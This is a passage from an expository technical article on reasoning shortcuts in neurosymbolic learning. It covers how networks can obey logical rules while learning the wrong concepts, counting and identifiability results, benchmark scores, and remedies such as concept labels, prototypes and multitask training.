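In another reply to Sutton, Marra and colleagues, who support neurosymbolic methods, argue that symbolic methods are "already central" to the development of frontier models. These models use solvers and proof checkers while they work, and developers use the same tools to supervise training. Some solvers can reason about millions of variables at once, which no person can do. If even the largest models benefit from such tools, scale hasn't made symbolic reasoning obsolete.

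Someone who agrees with Sutton can accept all of this. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that make the best use of computation, and a solver is largely a search program. It contains general rules of logic but no knowledge of roads or pedestrians, so its success is weak evidence for building human concepts into a network.

Adding a solver also doesn't change the network's own concepts. If the model in the ambulance reports a pedestrian as a red light, the solver can't detect the mistake because it has no access to the road itself. Marra and colleagues recognise this problem and count shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges.

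Using a proof checker in training is harder to dismiss, because its feedback changes the network's weights and may also change its concepts. But the checker rewards proofs only for being valid. That may be enough in mathematics, where the definitions are part of the formal system. A network that drives a car, however, could prove every theorem about "pedestrians" correctly and still apply the word to the wrong things.

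## Whether obeying the rules settles what the concepts mean

Researchers who train networks under rules hope that, with enough rules, a network can obey them only by learning the intended concepts. The addition rule can ensure this for digits, but the driving rule can't make a network distinguish pedestrians from red lights. Since 2023, several groups have worked out what determines whether a set of rules is enough, and an operator can now sometimes check this before training.

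### Shortcuts as remappings

The mathematics is simpler if one ignores the pixels and compares the list $g$ of true concept values in an image with the list $c$ of values that the concept extractor outputs. A remapping $\alpha$ turns each true list into the extractor's output, $c = \alpha(g)$. If the concepts are correct, $\alpha$ is the identity, which leaves every list unchanged. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that this simplification loses nothing if the extractor gives the same output for all images with the same true concepts, because each such extractor corresponds to exactly one remapping.

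The rules supply a function $\beta$ from concepts to answers. A remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

The left side is the answer that follows from the reported concepts, and the right side is the correct answer. The definition assumes that each image shows unambiguously which concepts are present, and that each combination of concepts has exactly one correct answer. Both assumptions hold in the standard digit and driving benchmarks, but the first can fail on a real road, where a parked van can hide a pedestrian.

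In the driving task, each list has two entries, "red light" and "pedestrian", and three of the four combinations mean "stop". An extractor gets every answer right as long as it reports some "stop" combination in each of the three "stop" situations. That allows $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ remappings. One is the identity, and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut swaps red lights and pedestrians, and another reports a red light and no pedestrian every time the car has to stop.

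The swap also leaves the semantic loss unchanged. For the "stop" image from earlier, the combinations that agree with the label have these probabilities before and after a swap:

| Combination | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2 | Red light 0.2, pedestrian 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The loss depends only on the total, so it is the same in both cases. Further training doesn't correct the swapped network either, because training on "stop" images mostly raises whichever probability is already higher. In the swapped network that is "pedestrian", even when the image shows only a red light.

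### Two sums and two bits

Marconato and colleagues use a tiny version of digit addition to show how a network can get sums right with the wrong digits. The training set has only two examples. An image of a 4 and an image of a 5 have the label 9, and an image of a 3 and an image of a 2 have the label 5. If $f(a)$ is again the extractor's reading of the digit $a$, it has to satisfy

$$f(4) + f(5) = 9, \qquad f(3) + f(2) = 5.$$

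The intended reading does this, but so does the following one:

| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the first sum becomes $3 + 6 = 9$ and the second becomes $1 + 4 = 5$. The network misreads every digit but still gets both sums right. If it later adds a 2 and a 4, it will calculate $4 + 3 = 7$.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so $10 \times 6 = 60$ readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

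The other standard example is XOR, the rule that the answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Two bits have four combinations, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible remappings. A remapping fits the labels if it maps equal bits to equal bits and different bits to different bits. Each combination therefore has two permitted readings, which gives $2^4 = 16$ remappings that fit, 15 of them wrong. One of the 15 maps different bits to 01 and equal bits to 00, so its output doesn't show which bit was the 1.

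Now suppose the same extractor has to read each bit separately. It has only four options: read both values correctly, swap them, always report 0 or always report 1. If it always reports the same value, the bits look equal even when they differ, so the answer is wrong in those cases. Swapping is the only shortcut that survives. It misreads every bit but still gets every answer right, because it preserves whether the bits differ (01 becomes 10, for example).

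### The counting formula

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of remappings that the network can learn, and let $\text{supp}(G)$ be the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \text{supp}(G) \Big\} - 1.$$

The sum counts every remapping that fits all the labels, and subtracting 1 excludes the identity, so shortcuts exist if the result is above zero. The 2023 version of the formula did not subtract 1, so its threshold was one. The 2026 survey subtracts 1 but still puts the threshold at one. This must be a mistake, because XOR with a shared extractor has a shortcut even though the result is exactly one.

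The rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture together determine the count. The effect of each is easy to see in small examples.

| Factor | Change | Remappings that fit before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Replace "$C_1$ or $C_2$" with $2C_1 + C_2$ | 27 | 1 |
| Data | Add the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two above | 60 | 1 |
| Objective | Also require the network to redraw each digit from its reported value | 60 | 36 |
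| Architecture | Read each XOR bit separately | 16 | 2 |

The rule $2C_1 + C_2$ gives a different answer, from 0 to 3, for each combination of two yes-or-no concepts, so a network that confuses two combinations will get the answer wrong. With the extra sums, 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the correct readings of 4, 3 and 2.

Redrawing helps less because it only excludes readings that merge two digits. For example, a network that reads both 2 and 5 as "4" can satisfy the original two sums, but "4" doesn't specify which digit to draw. Thirty-six of the 60 readings, including the shortcut in the table of digits, keep all four digits apart and so remain.

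The network's architecture can greatly reduce the number of ways to obey the rules with the wrong concepts. If $M$ combinations of concepts share an answer, an unrestricted network can remap them among themselves in $M^M$ ways without changing the answer. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, which gives $10^{10}$ remappings for that sum. Multiplying over all the sums from 0 to 18 gives more than $10^{78}$ remappings for an extractor that looks at both images together, even if the training data contain every pair. One of these remappings swaps the digits, so the outputs labelled as the left digit give the right digit and vice versa. An extractor that processes each image separately and in the same way has only the correct solution. The success of digit addition as an example of learning from rules therefore owes as much to this design choice as to the rule.

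Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, because two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 remappings, three allow almost 17 million, and four allow about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A program called countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, writes the conditions as a logical formula with one solution for each remapping that fits. It then uses an approximate counter to estimate the number of solutions, and the estimate is close to the true number with high probability. An operator can run the program before training any network. The count assumes that the extractor handles the concepts separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current software.

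### Why more data may not help

Marconato and colleagues state the central negative result for an operator who has unlimited, correctly labelled data and complete, correct rules, and a network that can learn any function from images to concept probabilities. Even under these generous conditions, if two different sets of concept values lead to the same answer, and that answer occurs in the data, the correct extractor isn't the only optimal one, so the concepts are not identifiable in the statistical sense.

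The proof constructs a second extractor that fits the data as well as the correct extractor $f^*$. Suppose $f^*$ returns the concept report $p$ for some images, and $p'$ is a different report with $\beta(p) = \beta(p')$. The second extractor returns $p'$ for those images and agrees with $f^*$ everywhere else. Every answer then has the same probability under both extractors. This is true for any number of images, so collecting more of them can't help.

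A network without restrictions is safe from learning the wrong concepts only if every combination of concepts has its own answer, as with $2C_1 + C_2$. Most rules that operators care about give the same answer for many combinations, because their purpose is to reduce many situations to a few decisions. The two answers "stop" and "go" can't distinguish four combinations of lights and pedestrians, let alone the combinations of 41 labels in a road video.

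Yang and colleagues introduced a measure of how far a set of rules falls short, called knowledge complexity, in 2024. As Marconato and colleagues present it, the measure is the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out:

$$\text{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\, \#\{c : (c, y) \not\models K\} \,\Big].$$

For the driving rule, "go" rules out three of the four combinations, and "stop" rules out only one. If half of the training images have the label "stop", the knowledge complexity is

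$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.$$

The value reaches its maximum of 3 when each answer leaves only one combination. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the value is lower, some extractor has zero loss on the answers but an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts.

Suppose an image shows a red light and no pedestrian, and the extractor gives this correct combination a probability of only $\epsilon$ and puts the rest on "pedestrian and no red light". Under the driving rule, both combinations mean "stop", so the system stops with probability 1 and the loss on the answer is $-\ln 1 = 0$. The loss on the concepts is $-\ln \epsilon$, which is 4.6 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 13.8 for one in a million, and it has no upper limit. A perfect training score therefore doesn't limit how wrong the concepts can be.

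A training set of only "go" images would score the maximum of 3 on this measure, which limits what an operator can conclude from a high score. The network could learn the correct concepts for every image in that set without ever seeing a pedestrian.

### When the rules are enough

Digit addition avoids the negative result because of how the extractor reads the images. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied this kind of system in 2023. An example consists of $k$ images, and the same extractor assigns one concept to each of them. Their condition concerns groups in which all the concepts are the same. A rule is $k$-unambiguous if

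$$\beta(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

Addition meets this condition, since two twos make 4, two threes make 6, and no other pair of identical digits gives either sum. XOR fails it, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

If the condition holds, a network with few wrong answers must also have few wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the bound as

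$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big),$$

where $R_C$ is the share of wrong concepts and $R_Y$ is the share of wrong answers, as $R_Y$ approaches zero. The idea behind it is simple when the images in each example are independent draws. Suppose the extractor reads a fraction $e$ of all twos as threes. It will then misread both images in a fraction $e^2$ of the pairs of twos, and each time it will report a sum of 6 where the label is 4. Frequent misreadings therefore always cause wrong answers. This argument needs pairs of identical digits in the data, and the training set with only two sums has none, so its shortcuts survive even though addition is unambiguous.

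The guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. Ignoring constants, if 1% of answers are wrong, up to about 10% of concepts can be wrong for pairs, and up to about 32% for groups of four. Wang and colleagues also showed that a finite training set is enough if the extractor comes from a family of limited complexity. The number of examples in their guarantee grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon^k$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of wrong concepts the operator will accept. For an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that factor is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of four. The result also doesn't cover the car, which must read two different concepts from one image.

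Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved a more general result about the counting formula. The formula covers only definite remappings, which always turn the same true combination into the same reported one. A real extractor can also split its probability, for instance giving 70% to one combination and 30% to another. A count of zero therefore rules out every shortcut only if a further condition holds.

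This condition is called extremality, and it means that hedging between combinations with different answers must always cost something. Let $\omega$ be the inference layer, which turns concept probabilities into answer probabilities. For any two combinations $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different answers, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the condition is

$$\max_y \omega(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) c')_y \;<\; \max\Big( \max_y \omega(c)_y,\; \max_y \omega(c')_y \Big).$$

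A probabilistic logic layer for addition meets this condition. If the extractor gives 70% to the digit pair 0 and 1 and 30% to the pair 0 and 2, the layer gives 70% to the sum 1 and 30% to the sum 2. If the extractor had given 100% to either pair, the layer would have given 100% to that pair's sum.

The theorem is that the correct concepts are the only optimum when the count is zero, given extremality and the two assumptions about images and answers. The proof treats a hedging extractor as a weighted average of definite remappings. If any of these gave a wrong answer on the training data, hedging would lower the probability of the right answer there, and the extractor wouldn't be optimal. So every remapping in an optimal extractor's average must fit all the labels. When the count is zero, only the identity does, so the average contains nothing else.

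The inequality has to be strict, although Bortolotti and colleagues write it with "at most". An inference layer that rounds to the most probable combination before applying the rule would satisfy the weaker version. With such a layer, an extractor that gave the correct combination only 60% probability would still get every answer right with certainty, so training would not move the other 40% to the correct combination.

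### Confident guesses

When the data don't determine which of several readings is correct, one might want the network to be uncertain among them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for the readings that shortcuts can swap with one another, and treats giving them all equal probability as the ideal.

Many neurosymbolic systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because they give each concept its own independent probability. Take an XOR example with the label 1, for which the readings 01 and 10 are equally good. If the extractor expresses its doubt by giving each bit a probability of 0.5, the probability of the right answer is only

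$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

It can reach 1 only if the network assigns all probability to 01 or all to 10. Training therefore pushes the network towards a confident choice for which it has no evidence. An operator who takes high confidence as a sign of correct concepts would be misled.

### When the network learns the rules too

Concept bottleneck models and some neurosymbolic systems learn the inference layer as well as the concepts. If nobody labels the concepts, the network has even more freedom in what it can learn. Bortolotti and colleagues call the wrong solutions in this setting joint reasoning shortcuts.

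They first had to define a right solution, since such a network has no way of knowing the operator's names for things. It might use its first output for pedestrians and its second for red lights, with 1 meaning "absent". That does no harm if the inference layer makes up for both changes. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution of the form

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1} \psi^{-1}(c)\big),$$

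where $P$ reorders the concepts, $\psi$ renames the values of each one separately, and $\beta^*$ is the true rule. By this standard, the XOR network that swaps 0 and 1 has learned the intended concepts, although the operator still needs some labelled examples to find out which value is which.

Other solutions can fail on inputs unlike those in the training set. In one task, a network has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set includes pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The network can get every training answer right by reporting 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtracting the second value from the first. For a 7 and a 2 it calculates $1 - 0 = 1$, which correctly means "odd". For a 2 and a 7 it calculates $0 - 1 = -1$, which isn't a valid answer.

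A network can also learn the right concepts but combine them with a rule that is too simple. Bortolotti and colleagues observed this in experiments, where the learned inference layers were often much simpler than the true rule and failed on new combinations.

The counting formula still applies, but it now sums over all pairs of a remapping and a rule and subtracts every pair that counts as a right solution. As before, shortcuts exist if the result is above zero, and a count of zero together with extremality guarantees the intended concepts and rule. The counts are much larger, however. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report about 100,000 joint shortcuts, compared with 64 when the operator supplies the rule.

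The figure of 64 seems too low. Suppose the same extractor reads both digits and the training data contain every pair. The extractor then gets every answer right if it preserves the parity of every digit, which it can do in $3^3 \times 2^2 = 108$ ways, or if it reverses the parity of every digit, which it can do in $2^3 \times 3^2 = 72$ ways. One of these 180 solutions is the intended reading, and the other 179 are shortcuts. Supplying the rule still removes about 94% of the wrong solutions.

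### Testing a set of rules for uniqueness

An operator may care more about whether any shortcuts exist than about how many there are. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li showed in 2025 that a task of this kind is learnable exactly when the constraints on the concepts have a single solution. If several solutions remain, the error in the concepts depends on how much those solutions differ.

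*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a practical test of whether only one assignment of meanings to a network's outputs satisfies the constraints. The operator writes down the constraints and the intended meaning of each output. The software checks that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, excludes them, and uses a logic solver to search for another assignment that does. If the solver proves that none exists, the constraints determine the concepts.

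One example uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but the network can still read 2, 3 and 4 as "3, 2, 3" or as "4, 1, 2" and get the other two sums right. Both of these readings give two different digits the same name. If the operator also requires different digits to have different names, only the intended reading remains.

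Takemura and colleagues also looked for a simple property that would make the search unnecessary. If swapping two concept values turns one solution into another, a shortcut exists, so the absence of such swaps is necessary for a unique solution. They show with a small example that it isn't sufficient. Three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also fit. No swap of two values turns one solution into another, because all three values have to change at once. Nobody has yet found a complete set of structural conditions that guarantees uniqueness.

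The test is hard in general. One alternative assignment is enough to prove that shortcuts exist, and it is quick to verify, but proving that there are none can mean excluding an enormous number of candidates. Takemura and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. In practice, a search limited to 10,000 alternatives took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. Requiring different names left a unique solution in two of them. In both driving tasks, the search reached its limit with or without that requirement. However, the researchers represented these tasks with only a few artificial examples, and a full training set might rule out some of the alternatives.

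The requirement that different things get different names suits digits, since each image shows exactly one, but it can hide mistakes in a task like driving. If a network reports a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, it gives two things the same name, and a test that considers only one-to-one assignments would miss this. The software can also run without the restriction, which is better for such tasks.

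### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone trained a network under rules. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that produce the required pattern, so knowing the pattern would tell us little more than how many objects there are. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that in the actual world they refer to cherries and trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" stays true or false in exactly the same circumstances. Putnam concluded that the truth of whole sentences doesn't determine what the words in them refer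 to. Reasoning shortcuts are a restricted case of this problem, with training labels in place of true sentences. Newman and Putnam could reinterpret every term at once, but some sets of rules do have a unique solution because the car's answers remain tied to real stopping and going and its concepts have to be functions of real images.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems compare the best possible solutions but don't predict which one training will find. The driving rule has 26 shortcuts and one correct solution, but that doesn't mean a network has a 26 in 27 chance of learning a shortcut. Training gradually changes a particular set of starting weights, which makes some solutions much easier to reach than others. Red lights and pedestrians look very different, which may help a network tell them apart. But a preference for simple solutions could work against the operator, as it did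 in the experiments with learned rules.

The negative results also assume that the network can learn any function. A real network can't, so it may be unable to learn some of the shortcuts counted. Marconato and colleagues note that it is harder to count the solutions a particular architecture can learn, and that no theory yet combines the counting results with the bounds for finite data.

The positive results assume that the operator's rules are correct, and the identifiability theorem applies only to a network that reaches the optimum. The error bounds cover only situations like those in training, so an extractor could correctly identify every pedestrian and every red light in its training images and still misread an image that shows both, if no training image did.

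The theorems therefore establish when shortcuts can occur. Researchers have to measure how often trained networks learn them by comparing the concepts the networks predict with the true concepts.

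## What it takes to correct wrongly learned concepts

Most systems do badly when researchers check their concepts against human labels. Several remedies work well on handwritten digits, but none tried on real driving images has removed every shortcut.

### How often trained networks take shortcuts

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built a collection of tasks called rsbench and trained five kinds of system on three of them. The digit task is to add two handwritten digits that are both even or both odd, and only some of those pairs occur in training. The shape task is to decide whether pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern, such as each containing exactly two shapes of the same colour. The traffic task is to decide from computer-generated street scenes whether the car may go, stop or turn.

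The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| System | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Traffic: answers | Traffic: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
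| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The clearest sign of a shortcut is that DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right while misreading almost every digit. The bottleneck model had the best concept scores, but it was the only system given concept labels (about 700 examples in the traffic task). For the last two systems, the researchers had to read the concepts out with concept activation vectors, which adds noise.

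Some of the low concept scores have other causes. Logic Tensor Networks scored only 0.66 on the sums, so they hadn't fully learned the digit task either. Bortolotti and colleagues also chose tasks that provably allow shortcuts, so the table doesn't show how often operators would encounter shortcuts in other tasks.

BDD-OIA is a related test that uses real dashcam images, 16,082 of them for training. People labelled each image with the permitted actions and with 21 concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights. Researchers can hide the concept labels during training, then use them to grade the network. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained DeepProbLog this way and measured a concept score of 0.08. Marconato and colleagues report that such systems can still choose actions accurately on these images.

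### Concept collapse

A common shortcut is to use one concept for several different things. In the digit task, a network can read both a 2 and an 8 as a 5, because 5 + 5 is also 10. Bortolotti and colleagues measure this with concept collapse,

$$\text{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of concept values that the extractor could report and $p$ is the number that it reports at least once. DeepProbLog averaged 0.61 on the digit task, which is equivalent to using about four of the ten digits.

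Collapse misses shortcuts that don't merge different combinations of concepts. If the car's extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian" every time the car has to stop, it uses two of the four combinations of red lights and pedestrians, so its collapse is 0.5. An extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians gets both concepts wrong but uses all four combinations, so its collapse is 0. In the shape task, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 and a concept score of only 0.35. Occasional errors can also make collapse look lower than it is, because a value counts as used even if it appears only once.

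### The ambulance case

Bortolotti and colleagues used the traffic task to test the ambulance example, in which a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights is given a rule allowing vehicles to cross red lights in an emergency. They kept the concepts the same and added an "emergency" variable that switches between the ordinary and emergency traffic rules.

The answer score fell for all five systems. It went from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog, from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks, and from 0.60 to 0.45 for the bottleneck model. The ordinary network fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but the network using CLIP fell only from 0.90 to 0.81.

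These drops fit the prediction that wrong concepts fail when the rules change, but the differences between systems don't. The network using CLIP did best under the new rules despite having the lowest concept score, and the bottleneck model did worst despite having the highest. The purely neural systems complicate the comparison because they have no written rule for the operator to replace. The comparison also lacks a system with correct concepts, so it can't show how much of each drop comes from mistaking pedestrians for red lights.

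### Labelling the concepts

The shortcuts a network can learn depend on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture, so a remedy has to change at least one of these. Concept supervision changes the objective by adding a penalty for wrong concepts on images whose concepts people have labelled.

A few labels can be enough in principle. In the earlier example with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 readings of the digits fit. If the operator labels the 4s, the first sum also determines the reading of 5, and six readings remain. If the operator labels the 3s as well, only the correct reading remains.

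This calculation assumes that the network reads every 4 the same way. But a flexible network can learn the labelled images as exceptions and keep its shortcut on the rest. It can also learn the labelled combinations of concepts and misread the others, so Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case the operator may have to label every combination. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give about two million combinations.

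Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit task, but the concept score was still only 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.22 for a network with the semantic loss. On BDD-OIA, they labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images and pretrained DeepProbLog's extractor on them. Its concept score was 0.05, no better than without the labels. In a further test, a standard DeepProbLog model with these labels got worse at the concepts with more unlabelled images. This is probably because training on unlabelled images corrects the network only when it gets an action wrong, so it can drift back to a shortcut.

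### A few prototypes per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method makes better use of a few labels. The extractor turns each image into a list of numbers $z$. It does the same for the labelled examples of a concept $c$ and averages the results to get a prototype $\mu_c$. The probability that a new image shows $c$ depends on its distance from each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}}.$$

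For example, if an image is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for the digit 3 and 2 from the prototype for the digit 8, and is far from all the others, it is a 3 with probability 0.73.

Training rewards the network for classifying labelled images correctly and for following the rules on unlabelled ones. When the network breaks a rule, the correction depends mostly on the prototypes close to the image. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example of a dog picture and the rule that dogs and cats are mammals, the correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.0005 for "shark". In a standard network with the semantic loss, it is about 1.0 for each.

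Expanding the squares in the distance formula turns it into softmax, the usual output layer of a classifier, so the formula can't be the whole explanation. The difference is that a standard network can learn any weights for this layer, while here the weights are averages over labelled images, recomputed throughout training. The network therefore can't easily change what "3" means without also changing how it represents the labelled 3s.

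Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence. This requires all images of a concept to lie closest to the same prototype. Their concept scores for DeepProbLog suggest that the condition holds for simple images but not for real traffic:

| Task | Labels for prototypes | No concept labels | Pretraining on labels | Prototypes |
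|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 image per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Shapes | 1 image per concept | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For digits and shapes, the pretrained networks also had more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. The networks nearly matched the prototypes on shapes, which vary little between pictures.

On BDD-OIA, the prototypes doubled the concept score to 0.16 and reduced collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. But that score is still very low, and its standard deviation was 0.15. The extractor used more of its concepts than before, mostly in the wrong places. Two street scenes with pedestrians may have little else in common, so their lists of numbers needn't be close together. The prototypes also work less well when some concepts have no labelled example. On the shape task, leaving out the labels for one concept lowered the score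 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two lowered it to 0.42.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use prototypes without having to turn each task's rules into a differentiable penalty. For two digits with the sum 10, their method works as follows:

1. Before training, a solver lists pairs of digits that add up to 10.
2. The prototypes score the pairs. Suppose they give the first image 0.6 for "3" and 0.3 for "8", and the second image 0.5 for "7" and 0.2 for "2". The pair "3 and 7" then scores 0.30, and "8 and 2" scores 0.06.
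3. The scores become training targets. If these are the only two candidates, the target for the first image is "3" with probability 0.83 and "8" with probability 0.17.
4. In later rounds, the software randomly tries other valid pairs and tends to keep those with higher scores.

With one labelled image per digit, this method read 96% of digits correctly in the digit task. A 2023 method that searched the valid combinations without prototypes got 27%. On small sudoku boards labelled only "valid" or "invalid", the two methods got 99% and 32%. Galván-López and colleagues report concept accuracy at least as good as that of the earlier prototype method, with up to 50% less training time per epoch. They tested only on digits and simple shapes, so their results don't show whether the method would do better on BDD-OIA.

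### More rules and more tasks

An operator can also add a rule that makes a shortcut fail. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, it will break this rule whenever a pedestrian is on the road and the light is green.

Adding this rule requires no concept labels, but the training images must include pedestrians at green lights, and the network must recognise green lights correctly. The rule also doesn't correct the opposite mistake. A network that reports "pedestrian" for both pedestrians and red lights never reports a red light, so it can't break the new rule. An ambulance with this network would stop at red lights even in emergencies, which is safer than driving at people but defeats the purpose of the exception. In some tasks, such as addition, operators can't add a rule because they can't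 change how the task works. None of the results collected by Marconato and colleagues measure the effect of adding rules.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) change how a rule corrects the network. They write the rules as a matrix and connect each network output to exactly one logical statement, so that a violation can be traced directly to the output responsible. One of their tests removes all the labels for 6 and adds the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s if it never reports a 9 for upside-down images.

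Takemura and Inoue report fewer shortcuts of this kind on variants of the digit data, and fewer wrong readings in sums. However, in their example with sums, the rule for the sum 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, although 1 + 4 is also 5. The sum then determines both digits, which amounts to labelling them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information in the rules.

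Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts, because a shortcut has to work for all of them. Marconato and colleagues consider adding a second label to the two sums above. They say that if the network has to predict the product as well as the sum, only the intended reading remains. This isn't quite right, because 5 + 4 and 5 × 4 equal 4 + 5 and 4 × 5. A network can still swap 4 and 5, and it can also swap 2 and 3. Asking whether the first digit is larger rules out these swaps:

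| What the network must predict | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The operator could use the ambulance rule as a second training task. A red light then means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, while a pedestrian always means "stop". If the extractor reads the road the same way in both situations, the number of remappings that fit falls from 27 to 4. The three remaining shortcuts only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", so the ambulance would still stop for people.

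The operator has to collect answers for every task, though, and no general method exists for finding tasks that together rule out all shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues list this remedy as successful on digit addition and untested on the driving data.

### Penalties that need no concept labels

Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the image from the concepts. As the count for the two sums showed, this rules out merged concepts but not swapped ones. It also makes training slower and more complicated. A street scene is much harder to redraw than a digit, and Marconato and colleagues note that separating a pedestrian from the background would need more information, such as an outline. In the digit task, reconstruction alone gave concept scores of only 0.01 to 0.07.

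Contrastive learning doesn't require redrawing the image. It rewards the extractor for giving the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. Like redrawing, this discourages merging concepts, and it is easier to train, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning, so a 6 can't be turned upside down, because it would become a 9. Marconato and colleagues list no test of contrastive learning's effect on shortcuts in any of the tasks they compare.

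Entropy maximisation is simpler, and rewards the extractor for using all the concepts about equally often across a batch of images. This penalises a network that adds using only four of the ten digit concepts, but not one that uses all ten and assigns them to the wrong images. The reward can also be misleading when some concepts are rare.

Smoothing stops the extractor from becoming too confident about any one combination of concepts. This rules out shortcuts that always report a single combination, and one analysis found that it reduces the risk of wrong concepts. But the extractor can still get every answer right with wrong concepts if it divides its probability equally between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" whenever the car has to stop. Smoothing also conflicts with training on concept labels, which rewards confidence. The comparison by Marconato and colleagues has no results for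 smoothing or contrastive learning.

### Processing objects separately

The operator can also change the architecture so that the extractor processes one object at a time, which greatly reduces the number of shortcuts in digit addition. The extractor can then reuse what it learns about one object for the others, so it needs less data.

In traffic scenes, another network must first find the objects, and its mistakes enter the training data. Processing objects separately also doesn't prevent the confusion in the driving example, because an extractor given only a pedestrian can still label it a red light. Marconato and colleagues report that this remedy didn't prevent all shortcuts in the shape task. The remedy is untested on BDD-OIA.

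### Combining remedies

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies and combinations on the digit task. The table shows the concept scores.

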